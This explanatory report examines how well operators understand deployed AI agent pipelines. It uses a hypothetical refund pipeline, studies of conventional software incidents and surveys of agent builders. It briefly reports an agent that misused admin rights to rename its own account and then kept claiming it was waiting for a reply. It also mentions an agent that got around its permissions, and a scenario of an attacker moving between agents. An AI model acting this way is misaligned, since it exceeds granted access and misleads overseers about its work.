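# How well operators understand the AI agent pipelines they deploy

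## Agent pipelines and what it means to understand one

An agent pipeline is a running software system in which one or more language models choose steps, call other programs and pass results to one another. Companies use such pipelines to process insurance claims, migrate code and answer customers. The people responsible for a pipeline, its operators, may have written most of it or bought nearly all of it, or they may only approve what it proposes. How well they understand it has practical consequences, since an operator who does not know that a support pipeline can move money will not think to limit how much. Operators can fail to understand a pipeline even when its AI is not very capable and they could judge every single step.

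### A refund pipeline, part by part

Suppose an online shop wants software to handle refunds. It starts with a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, a model has no memory between calls and no means of acting. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a model as answering one prompt and then stopping. The prompt is the text given to the model. Some of it stays the same from case to case, such as the shop's instructions, and some is new, such as a complaint about a cracked mug. The whole prompt has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account in one call, so a rule that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the answer.

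To find the order for the mug, the model needs a tool, which is a program or service it can call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, giving the tool's name and a customer number. Ordinary code around the model then runs the database query and puts the answer into the context window for the next call. This code, together with its prompts and settings, is called the harness. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions and stops the loop.

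Engineers have not settled on a word for the parts of an agent that surround the model. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), an interview and survey study of people who build coding agents, treats the two as synonyms. The broad sense, everything around the model, is enough for most purposes. It matters more that an agent's behaviour depends on both the model and what surrounds it, since the same model can act quite differently with other prompts, tools or memory.

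A model with a harness and a few tools is already an agent. The shop also uses one model, called the orchestrator, to direct the rest. The orchestrator splits the job into pieces, gives each to a tool or another model, and combines the answers. The finished pipeline has five parts.

| Part | Kind | What reaches it | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | model | the customer's message and every reply from the other parts | the next request, and at the end a message to the customer |
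| Record lookup | tool | a customer number | orders, prices, dates, past refunds |
| Policy checker | model | the refund rules and the orchestrator's summary of the case | approval or refusal, with a reason |
| Payment tool | tool | an order number and an amount | a receipt or an error |
| Reviewer | model | the orchestrator's summary, the policy answer and the receipt | a pass, or a flag for a human |

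Only the orchestrator receives the customer's own words. The policy checker and the reviewer both work from its summary, so a mistake in the summary reaches both. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes this as a general weakness of orchestrated designs, in which the delegates usually cannot see the full task and the orchestrator's failures affect everything downstream.

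For the cracked mug, the natural order is lookup, policy check, payment, review, reply, but nothing in the table enforces it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and picks its tools. The refund pipeline counts as an agent because its orchestrator chooses the next call each time.

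That makes it somewhat more ambitious than most systems that firms run. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted people in insurance, finance and online marketplaces for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, and found customer-facing agents with narrow jobs and strict limits. Some of these systems worked in stages, often with one agent active at a time and the original request passed on in full. Outside coding, few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to each other.

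### Three kinds of operator

Suppose a software firm sells the harness. Its engineers can read the loop line by line and know when it discards old messages, but they do not know which tools the shop has attached or what its refund rules are. The shop's technical team is in nearly the opposite position. It chose the tools, wrote the prompts and holds the payment credentials, but the model, harness and payment service come from three different companies. The support supervisor sees a line on a screen (refund of $84, order 5512, approve?) and a queue of similar lines below it.

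Real teams often fill more than one of these roles. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in live or late pilot use. In 70% of cases the team used an off-the-shelf model without retraining it, and in 85% it wrote its own application code without a third-party framework. Most teams were therefore building a harness around someone else's model. The sample leans towards experienced builders whose systems worked, and less experienced buyers may differ. Reid and colleagues (2026) observed that suppliers now let organisations procure agents without in-house technical expertise.

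Operators understand less of a pipeline when they buy parts of it. Anthropic warns that frameworks add layers that can hide the underlying prompts and responses, and reports that wrong assumptions about how frameworks work internally are a common source of customer error. Anthropic sells models and has an interest in developers calling them directly, but it also sees many customers' mistakes.

Policy documents divide the roles in other ways. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), Singapore's framework calls for clear responsibilities for developers, deployers, operators and end users. That division suits accountability, but sorting people by what they can see and what they can change is more useful for assessing understanding.

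### Why leave superhuman components out

A superhuman component is a part whose individual outputs a competent person could not judge even with time and the relevant records. The refund pipeline has none, because anyone with the order record, the rules and the receipt could tell whether a given lookup, ruling or payment was right.

Some models in 2026 exceed people at some tasks, and for those tasks the condition fails. Their abilities are uneven, though. In 2025, Reid and colleagues gave the example of a model that shows superhuman skill on expert coding problems but botches a basic web page. Leaving out components that exceed people helps isolate the cause of an operator's difficulty. If an operator still can't understand a pipeline made entirely of steps a person can judge, the model's superiority can't be the explanation, and the difficulty would remain even if no model exceeded people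 at anything. Better-than-human components would add to it. Even without them, an operator can fail to understand a pipeline because of how its steps combine, their volume, changes to them or missing records.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a run that shows how an agent's steps can combine to cause a failure. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to how the steps connect.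 Renaming the account was arguably an error by itself, and a person watching at that moment would surely have objected, but someone who checked later would have seen only an agent waiting for an answer.

Volume can keep operators from understanding a pipeline even when nothing goes wrong. If the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a day and each run takes eight steps, checking every step for one minute takes about 267 hours, a full working day for 33 people. Change can make accurate knowledge out of date. Lyu and colleagues describe an effect they call "change nothing, change everything", in which a supplier updates its model and an agent's planning and tool use shift, although the agent's builders have changed neither code nor prompts. Missing records can make a past decision impossible to check. Suppose the policy checker based a ruling on a page of rules that someone has since edited. A competent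 person could have judged the ruling on the day it was made, but nobody can judge it now without a copy of the old page.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from four other countries, lists deception by a model among the risks of agents. This report sets deception aside because it is a different problem from how well operators understand their pipelines. Reid and colleagues also set it aside in 2025, arguing that most organisational risk at the time came from unreliable models and that few problems came from deception.

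### How the possibilities multiply

Among *n* parts there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that can affect each other, so the refund pipeline's five parts form 10 pairs. The orchestrator exchanges messages directly with the other four parts, and the remaining six pairs interact only through what it passes along. For instance, the record lookup and the reviewer never communicate directly, but if the lookup starts returning prices in cents, the reviewer may approve a sum a hundred times too large. If the shop adds a fraud score, a stock system, an email tool, a translation model and a store of past cases, the pipeline will have ten parts and 45 pairs. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, and the count only measures how many possible interactions somebody would have to rule out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of this kind of trouble, saying that tightly coupled parts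 make system-level failures from subtle incompatibilities more likely.

The number of possible sequences grows faster than the number of pairs. If the orchestrator has four possible actions at each step (look up, check policy, pay, review) and a run lasts six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. In 2,016 of them a payment comes before any policy check, and 1,909 contain more than one payment. The sequences are not equally likely, since a decent model will follow the sensible order nearly every time. Still, an operator who relies on the model to choose the order has to trust it across all of them. A few lines of code in the payment tool can rule out both groups by refusing to pay without a recorded approval or to pay twice on one order. Many teams limit the number of possible sequences by keeping runs short. Of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey, 68% took at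 most ten steps before a human had to step in, and 47% took fewer than five.

Small error rates accumulate too. If each of ten hand-offs is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Nearly one refund in five would contain a mistake, even though each hand-off looks excellent on its own. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s*. If accuracy per step is a constant *p* and the model does not correct its own errors, the number is ln *s* / ln *p*. For a 50% chance of success, this is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and 69 at 99%, so one more percentage point of accuracy roughly doubles the length.

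Wang and colleagues treat this formula only as a baseline, because a run can recover from an error and because one error can make the next more likely. In their small illustrative model, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about a tenth of all runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten survive. The parameters are invented, but for the shop, too, a reviewer that catches mistakes can matter more than a slightly better orchestrator.

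*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that even a million-step chain can run without errors when the task is broken into the smallest possible steps, so that an agent can focus on one at a time. At 98% accuracy per step, there would be practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. But the method assumes that someone has already defined the steps. A refund pipeline whose orchestrator chooses its steps as it runs does not meet that assumption, and how to find a good decomposition remains an open question.

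### Four tests of understanding

As a working definition, an operator understands a pipeline if they can say what it contains and what it can access, predict its behavior, diagnose its failures, and change it without surprises. Research on how engineers understand large conventional software has its own accounts of understanding.

The shop's team should be able to list the pipeline's contents: the model and version behind each of the three model parts, the prompts, the tools and the credentials. The pipeline's reach is harder to establish. The payment tool takes an order number and an amount, but its credential may permit payments to any account. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a similar invented scenario. An organisation lets an agent sort support tickets, and adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access that nobody reviews properly. An attacker takes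 over the component. Because the agent still relies on old permission decisions and the system lacks internal barriers, the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A team could have listed every component in that system and still failed the test, because it didn't know that an attacker could get from the scheduling component to the billing and refund agents.

The easiest way to check whether operators can predict what a pipeline will do is to give them a new case. Suppose a lamp bought with a voucher arrived late, and the customer requests a refund one day after the 30-day refund period ends. The operator has to predict whether the pipeline will pay, and how much, or pass the case to a person. The same case can turn out differently on different runs, so the right prediction is often a rate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example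 of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, and so succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

An operator may do better to predict a limit, for example that no refund above $100 goes out without human approval. Such limits hold best when code enforces them. Lyu and colleagues conclude from their interviews that prompt instructions can guide an agent but do not reliably constrain it.

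Diagnosis means identifying the part and the step at which a failed run went wrong. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", after which a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units. A similar error could occur in the refund pipeline if the orchestrator's summary gave the price of the $8.40 mug as $84. The policy checker would approve the refund because a cracked mug qualifies, the supervisor would approve it because $84 is an unremarkable sum, and the reviewer would pass it because the summary and receipt agree. All five parts and a human would have handled the refund, but the fault would be one miscopied number in the summary.

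To find that number, the operator needs a trace, the stored record of the run, that includes both the lookup's raw answer and the summary. A log of each part's errors would not help, because no part reported one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, makes the same point about coding systems, where instrumentation can record failures within components but miss those at the boundaries between them. The closing message to the customer does not establish what happened either. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's record from its outcome. A booking agent may end by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

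Change is the most demanding of the four because it draws on the others. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and someone edits the rules that the policy checker receives. The reviewer's prompt may still mention 30 days, in which case the reviewer will flag correct refusals. The store of past cases, if the shop has added one, will be full of refunds granted on day 20, which the new rules don't allow. The operator passes the test by predicting which behaviour will change and then confirming that nothing else did. To confirm this, the operator needs a fixed set of old cases to rerun. Anthropic observes that without one, teams cannot tell a real regression from noise. The same set is also the shop's best protection when the model's supplier makes a change the shop didn't ask for.

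In practice, a person can have some of these abilities without the others. A supervisor who has seen a pipeline handle a thousand refunds may predict its behavior very well but be unable to name any of its components. The developer of the harness may change the loop confidently without knowing that, at a particular company, the loop can issue payments. A team can also pass a test that none of its members would pass alone, as long as whoever knows the credentials talks to whoever edits the prompts.

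## How engineers understand large conventional software

Engineers struggled to understand large software systems long before those systems contained language models. A team that runs an ordinary website may be as puzzled by a slow page as the shop's team is by a wrong refund. Knowing how well experts understand systems made entirely of conventional code helps us judge how much difficulty agents add.

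### Three incidents from a workshop in a snowstorm

SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* describes a March 2017 meeting in New York. About 20 people attended from SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University. Each company's team presented one of its own incidents, which it had contained before it became a full outage, and the other teams questioned them about it.

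One incident began when a team needed a new server for testing. The automated setup failed because the company's software repository held a version of Apache, a common web server program, that did not work with one of the new applications. The team set up servers with Chef, a tool that follows written recipes, so someone changed the recipe to install the newest Apache. The engineers believed that setting up one server could not affect the others. But by default the upgrade applied to every machine, and Chef checked for new recipes every ten minutes. It began upgrading several hundred servers, and the new Apache failed to start on them.

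Because Chef staggered its upgrades, the site slowed gradually, and the engineers had to ask how many machines they could lose while they looked for the cause. They had also lost some of their monitoring tools, which depended on Apache. They noticed the problem quickly and restarts worked, but clearing up all the effects took several hours. The site stayed up in the meantime because the update process was broken on a few servers, which kept running the old version.

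At another company, a normally reliable system spread over several servers became extremely slow to start. On the main server, even listing the files in a folder took minutes. The engineers found nothing unusual on any of the servers, and the internal network seemed normal. They rearranged the network to start the system from a backup server, which appeared to solve the problem until the backup slowed down too. They began preparing for a major outage.

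The trouble came from Logstash, which collected log messages from the main server. Logstash was accepting messages only now and then, so they piled up in the main server's network buffer, and the server's own logging began to stall. This would normally have done little harm, but the company had also installed snoopy, a program that records every command an operator types, for auditors and for reconstructing incidents. Snoopy intercepted each command and tried to write it to the log. The log could not take the entry, so the command hung until snoopy stopped trying. The commands that engineers typed to find the fault all hung this way and added to the traffic that was causing it. When the engineers shut down Logstash, the system finished starting.

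The remaining incident involved a message queue that the company bought as a hosted service from an outside firm. A service that built and tested code for hundreds of teams stopped responding, and its engineers restarted the worker machines more than once before they suspected the queue. The firm's console showed the queue as healthy, and the firm assured them that it was not at fault. The engineers moved to a new queue anyway, and the service recovered.

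A competent engineer could have examined any single component in these incidents, such as Logstash or snoopy, and explained what it did. In each case the fault lay in an interaction that nobody had thought of, and SNAFUcatchers found that the vulnerabilities had been there for weeks or months before a minor event triggered them. One participant called such a hidden weakness "dark debt". Because it exists mainly in the interactions between components, engineers cannot find it by inspecting the components one at a time.

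The workshop establishes that skilled people who run a system every day can be badly wrong about how it works. A common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way." The workshop cannot be used to estimate how often experts are surprised, because the companies chose the three incidents themselves. The teams had every reason to pick interesting failures, and nobody recorded the far more numerous days when the engineers' expectations were right.

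### Understanding a system through its screens

Engineers can't observe a running program directly, so they type commands, read text and graphs on a screen, and infer what the software is doing. SNAFUcatchers picture this as a horizontal line with people above it and software below. This "line of representation" consists of the screens, keyboards and other interfaces through which all contact with the software passes. Engineers rely on a mental model of the system to interpret what they see there and to predict what a command will do.

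In the Logstash incident, the information on screen misled a capable team. The engineers saw that the main server was slow, so they examined it. They did not consider a cause further downstream, where the delay originated, until late in the incident.

Mental models also go out of date as colleagues and suppliers change the software. Woods' theorem holds that as a system becomes more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. The theorem is named after David Woods, an Ohio State researcher who studies how people handle failures in complex systems. It is a generalisation from cases, not a proved result, and it includes no measure of complexity or accuracy, so nobody can calculate how fast accuracy falls. It also applies only to a single agent's model, and a team whose members know different parts of the system may do much better.

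Grayson (2019), in *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response*, used chat logs to reconstruct how a team diagnosed a website slowdown. The site ran from two data centres, and early one morning it became slow almost everywhere at once. Some engineers blamed the store that kept frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer, who could see measurements that the others could not, dismissed the memory theory and found unusually heavy traffic between the two centres. Someone else remembered that the company had started sending each centre's backups to the other earlier that week. The backups ran weekly, so the change had done no harm until that night. The group took about an hour to work out the explanation, and no member seems to have known all of it at the start.

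This suggests a different standard for expertise than a written test would apply. SNAFUcatchers quote a remark that engineers' collective skill "is in being able to update our model efficiently and appropriately". Experts come to an incident with an incomplete picture and correct it as they go. Of the four tests of understanding, they may do poorly at prediction but still do well at diagnosis if they can investigate.

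### How much of the work is comprehension

Developers spend much of their time working out what existing software does. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), recorded 78 professional developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies, for 3,148 working hours in total. For two weeks, a program on each developer's computer logged mouse and keyboard events in programming tools, web browsers and document editors, then sorted the activity into categories. On average, comprehension took about 58% of the time, navigating files and web pages took 24%, and editing took 5%.

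The 58% figure depends on counting any pause longer than one second and shorter than five minutes as comprehension, on the assumption that a developer who has stopped typing is thinking. Some of those developers were surely thinking about what to write next, or about something unrelated to the code. As a check, Xia and colleagues filmed the screens of two developers for four hours each and asked them to label what they had been doing. The labels matched the program's totals to within a quarter of a percentage point, but two people labelling their own pauses from a video is weak evidence. The small share of time spent editing is more reliable, since typing is easy to detect.

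Developers with less than three years of experience spent 66% of their time on comprehension, against 44% for those with more than five. The share was about 63% on released products and about 54% on products still in development. It was also higher on projects with more third-party libraries, and one developer explained that the team had to understand what was in the libraries. This would fit the difficulty operators have with bought components. But there were only seven projects. Those with many libraries were all written in Java and those with few were all in C#, so the language or its tools could account for part of the difference.

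Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which a developer spent more than 20 minutes on comprehension. Missing or inadequate code comments were among the causes in 46% of these sessions, and missing, ambiguous or incomplete documents were among the causes in 40%. Developers therefore spent much of their effort recovering knowledge that somebody once had but didn't write down.

### Structure, flows and reasons

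In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* (around 2020), Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers for about an hour each on what it means to understand a whole system. Afterwards, 56 professionals, including eight of the interviewees, rated their agreement with statements drawn from the results. Most of the respondents worked in Israel and the researchers found them through personal contacts, so the study is more useful for drawing distinctions than for measuring how common a view is.

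The interviewees distinguished a system's structure from its flows. The structure is the components and how they nest and connect. Flows are the paths that control and data take through the components as the system runs. For the refund pipeline, the table of five parts describes the structure, while lookup, policy check, payment, review and reply make up a flow. On a scale from −3 to 3, survey respondents gave 2.3 to the statement that understanding the main flows is important and 1.7 to the statement that flows can be hard to understand from the code alone. One interviewee saw the difference between structure and flows when engineers eventually fixed a badly performing tracking system by improving the camera's exposure, without changing the tracking component.

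Levy and Feitelson also distinguish two depths of understanding. Black-box understanding of a component means knowing what it does and how to use it, while white-box understanding means knowing how it turns input into output. Black-box understanding is enough to use a well-designed component, but repairing or restructuring one requires white-box understanding. Even users sometimes need it, because details that a component should hide can affect what happens outside it. For example, a function may use up memory that other functions need, although its description mentions only a result.

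Some of the knowledge engineers need is not in the code. Levy and Feitelson call this knowledge "unboxable", and it covers the assumptions and reasons behind a design. In the refund pipeline, for example, the reviewer sees a summary instead of the customer's message. The builder may have wanted to protect private details or save money on model calls, or may not have thought about it. Someone who wants to show the reviewer the full message needs to know which it was, but the answer may not be in the prompts or the code. When a developer leaves and the documents are poor, this knowledge is lost.

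Few people understand a whole system well. Interviewees most often estimated that about 20% of developers do on teams where each developer looks after particular components. In one project, where teams built features that cut across all the components, about half of the developers could handle complex system-wide problems. These figures are impressions rather than test results, but they are consistent with the backup incident, in which the knowledge was spread over several people.

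The interviewees wanted to avoid having to understand software where they could, and several considered a design good if it let them work without understanding much of it. Automated tests help because developers can change unfamiliar code and run the tests to see whether anything else has broken. One interviewee called such tests an "automation of understanding". Two others said that developers did not regard working this way as good practice. Tests also catch only the kinds of breakage that somebody thought to test for.

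### What is lost when the builders leave

In a much older paper, *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the most important knowledge of a program cannot be written down. He proposed that programmers' main product is a theory in their heads, and that the code and documents are secondary. In this sense of "theory", which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, people who have a theory of something can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

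According to Naur, programmers with a theory of their program can do three things that a stranger cannot do by reading its documents. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world. They can say why each part is the way it is. And when someone asks for a change, they can see how the new demand resembles what the program already does, and so fit it into the existing design.

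Naur's case for the theory view rests mainly on this last ability. Any program in use will need changes, and there are usually many ways to make a change that produce the right output. Some extend the program's design, while others are patches that gradually ruin it. To tell them apart, a programmer has to recognise similarities between situations in the world. Naur argues that nobody can reduce this recognition to rules, just as nobody can reduce the similarity between two faces or two tunes to rules. If he is right, even complete documentation cannot contain it.

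He supports this with two cases. In one, a group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and advice from the first group, but several of their major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and its documents discussed at length. The first group spotted the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

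The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked with it since its design. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documents that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, yet they regularly had problems that the installers could easily solve.

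In the two cases Naur drew from his own and his acquaintances' experience, good documents and motivated readers were not enough, but a short conversation with someone who knew the design often was. Levy and Feitelson's interviewees say much the same about reasons and assumptions. Code written by a model may have no human builder who ever held its theory. Two cases cannot show that documents fail in principle. Better documents might have helped, and the second group did finish a working compiler with the original authors' advice.

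Naur says a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may go on running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive it by rebuilding the theory. On this view, we should expect to find old systems that work every day but that their owners find very hard to change or replace.

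The United States government has many systems of this kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in *Information Technology* (2025) that the government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and that agencies have typically reported spending about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. In 2019 GAO identified the ten critical old systems most in need of modernisation. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three. FedScoop reported that the other seven were between 23 and 59 years old, and that the old systems supported services such as health care and tax processing.

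GAO's newer list has 11 systems. Eight use outdated programming languages, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization*. The eight include Treasury systems that run on assembly code and COBOL, a business language from around 1960. The trade publication FEDmanager noted that few available workers have the skills to support COBOL. GAO found that agencies had not fully documented their modernisation plans for eight of the 11 systems.

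These figures are consistent with Naur's prediction but don't test it. GAO did not measure how well anyone understood the systems, and tight budgets or a fear of interrupting tax collection would also delay replacement. More direct testimony comes from two developers in Xia and colleagues' study who had led a project to rebuild legacy systems with few or no documents. One recalled that developers had to spend more than 90% of their time on comprehension. This is not a measurement, but it gives some idea of how much work it takes to rebuild a lost theory.

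### How far the comparison with agent pipelines holds

Like the engineers in these studies, the people who run agent pipelines have partial and outdated mental models, and for many of the same reasons. The refund pipeline's parts can interact in ways that nobody planned, as Logstash and snoopy did. Its team depends on suppliers whose assurances may be wrong, as the users of the hosted message queue did. If the person who wrote the prompts leaves, the team may no longer know the reasons for them. All of these problems can occur without a language model, so AI is not to blame for every gap in an operator's knowledge.

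In an agent pipeline, the same input routinely leads to different runs. This is less common in conventional software, though Levy and Feitelson list programs that do several things at once among the hardest to understand, because the timing can vary. If a rerun of the cracked-mug case produces the right refund of $8.40, the team still doesn't know whether the fault is gone. The order of an agent's steps can also vary, whereas in conventional code a programmer wrote down the possible flows, even if nobody can easily see them all. An accurate diagram of the pipeline's structure therefore omits much of what experienced engineers consider most important to know.

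Another difference is that the model's behaviour depends on weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and nobody wrote by hand. Researchers can explain some of what happens in a model, but nobody can justify each weight as Naur's programmer could justify each part of a program. No builder has the full theory of the model, so rehiring the original team would not supply it. People do write the prompts, tools and harness, and can have a theory of those parts in Naur's sense.

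Engineers have always used components without looking inside them. One of Levy and Feitelson's interviewees gave the example of a file compression library, which a developer can treat as a black box. Such a library has an exact contract that a simple test can check: unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. But the policy checker's contract is to apply the refund rules sensibly, including to cases the rules' author didn't foresee. Its operator can learn how it treats odd cases only by trying them, and may have to try them again after the supplier updates the model.

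Agent pipelines are in one respect easier to understand than conventional software, because many of their intermediate steps are in plain language. A support supervisor who cannot read code can read the orchestrator's summary, compare the price in it with the order record, and notice that $84 should be $8.40. The same supervisor would not know what a full network buffer meant. This advantage is limited because a model's stated reason for a ruling is generated text and may leave out what actually determined it. But when the text states a fact that the operator can check against a record, it can make diagnosis much easier.

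A strong objection to treating incomplete understanding as a crisis is that engineers keep very large systems running without ever understanding them completely, and sometimes repair faults they cannot explain. Grayson describes a website where a small fraction of requests kept disappearing. A network engineer looked at the load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, and found an old rule that sent traffic to a machine the company no longer had. A newly added rule had somehow reactivated the old one. The engineer removed both, and the errors stopped. The two rules should have been independent, and when the incident ended the engineers had several theories about why the rules had interacted but no agreed answer.

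Engineers can keep a system working without understanding it completely, whatever the law may require of people who oversee AI. But the engineers in these cases could read logs, type commands, consult colleagues who knew other parts of the system, and undo changes that had gone wrong. They also worked on their systems continuously. SNAFUcatchers estimate that without this work, most internet platforms would fail within weeks and all of them within a year.

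The shop's technical team can use some of the same methods if it keeps good records and can reach its suppliers. It cannot undo everything, because a customer may already have spent a refund issued by mistake. The supervisor at the approval screen can do far less. If the screen shows only an amount and an order number, the supervisor can refuse a refund that looks wrong but cannot investigate one that looks right.

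## What the builders of deployed agents report

Many builders keep their pipelines small so they don't have to depend on an approval screen. They fix the order of the steps, restrict what the agent can change, and have someone who knows the subject check the result. If most operators work this way, they may understand their pipelines quite well. The main evidence that most do comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey.

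The survey ran from 28 July to 29 October 2025 and received 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The figures for deployed agents come from the 86 responses that described systems in production or being piloted. Respondents could skip any question, so many figures are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
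| The agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | the same 60 |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 surveyed systems, several answers allowed |
| Another model checks the output | 52% | the same 31 |
| The builders fixed the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team built without a third-party framework | 85% | the same 20 |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | the same 20 |

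### Short runs on fixed paths

One of the interviewed teams runs an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The builders chose these tasks and their order, and the model decides how to carry out each one.

Such limits make a pipeline much easier to predict. With the refund orchestrator's four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ten-step runs, but only 4⁴ = 256 four-step runs, and only one run if the sequence is fixed. A model can misread a price as easily in a fixed sequence as in one it chooses, but in a fixed sequence the operator knows which step should have read the price.

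Builders also limit what an agent can change. Six of the interviewed teams gave their agents read-only access. One such agent investigates faults in running systems and proposes a plan, and engineers decide what to carry out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from the real one. Another team wrote its own layer of functions between the agent and the production tools. One team tried to give its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but the agent could get around them where tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For the refund pipeline, read-only access would mean that the agent prepares each refund and an employee pays it, so the team would know that no fault in the orchestrator could send money by itself.

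Writing the harness in-house should help too, since the team can read all of it. Interviewees said the basic loop was simple enough to write directly, and two teams had started with a framework and later replaced it with their own code. But 61% of the deployed agents in the survey used a third-party framework. The researchers began their interviews with teams they knew at large technology companies with AI research groups, and such teams are probably better able than most to write a harness themselves.

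A pipeline with short runs can still be large, because the survey counted steps between human interventions. Some of the interviewed teams had pipelines with more than 20 subtasks. About half of 33 surveyed systems had a main prompt of under 500 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but four had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, which is several thousand words. According to the interviews, long prompts often grow over time as teams add safeguards, exceptions and policies, so even a five-step pipeline can depend on a prompt that no current employee has read in full.

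Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. Developers often lack mature controls for their agents' risks, so they cut back the autonomy or simplify the goals that made the agents attractive. They also tend to address risks to the product and the business before risks to users' privacy. Pan and colleagues' interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, although 69% of 29 surveyed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data. The shop's team might know a lot about wrong refunds but very little about where customers' addresses go.

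The sample favours systems that worked, and it probably misses teams that had lost track of their agents, since those teams had little reason to volunteer. Research prototypes ran for many more steps than deployed agents. Pan and colleagues believe that builders experiment with autonomy and then reduce it before release, but perhaps the longer-running prototypes never reached customers. The researchers describe their results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The results do establish that serious teams in several industries chose simple designs for control and reliability.

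### How these teams check their agents

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 23 of 31 respondents (74%) used human checks to evaluate their deployed agents. Pan and colleagues write in their summary that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several answers, so the result doesn't show that human checks mattered more than others. Sixteen respondents used a second model as a judge, and most of them also used human checks.

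In the interviews, every team that used a model as a judge also used human review. The judge gives each final answer a confidence score. Answers above a threshold go straight through. An expert checks the rest, plus a fixed share of those above the threshold, for example 5%. If the shop's judge scored all 2,000 daily refunds above the threshold, a person would check 100 runs a day. At eight minutes per run, this would take about 13 hours, compared with 267 for checking everything. But a fault affecting one refund in a thousand would occur about twice a day, and the sample would catch one case about every ten days, assuming the reviewer recognised it.

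Human reviewers examine runs that have already happened. To check a change, a team needs a set of test cases, like the one the shop needed for its new refund period. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set with known correct answers. Those 15 teams lacked the most direct way to confirm that a change had no side effects, and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old.

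Teams building agents found them hard to test. One team spent months writing roughly 40 test scenarios and another six months expanding the set to about 100. A company that built voice agents found a common benchmark impractical because every client had its own tools and products. Three teams tried to test agents with the automated tests they already used for conventional software, but found no good way to do it because the agents' output varied and a program could not easily judge it. Some teams also cannot learn quickly from live use. When an AI agent handling insurance makes a mistake, the team may find out only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

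Keeping a pipeline simple partly makes up for this, because a change to a short, fixed sequence can cause trouble in fewer places. It doesn't help much with rewording a prompt, which can affect every case the agent handles.

### Longer runs since 2025

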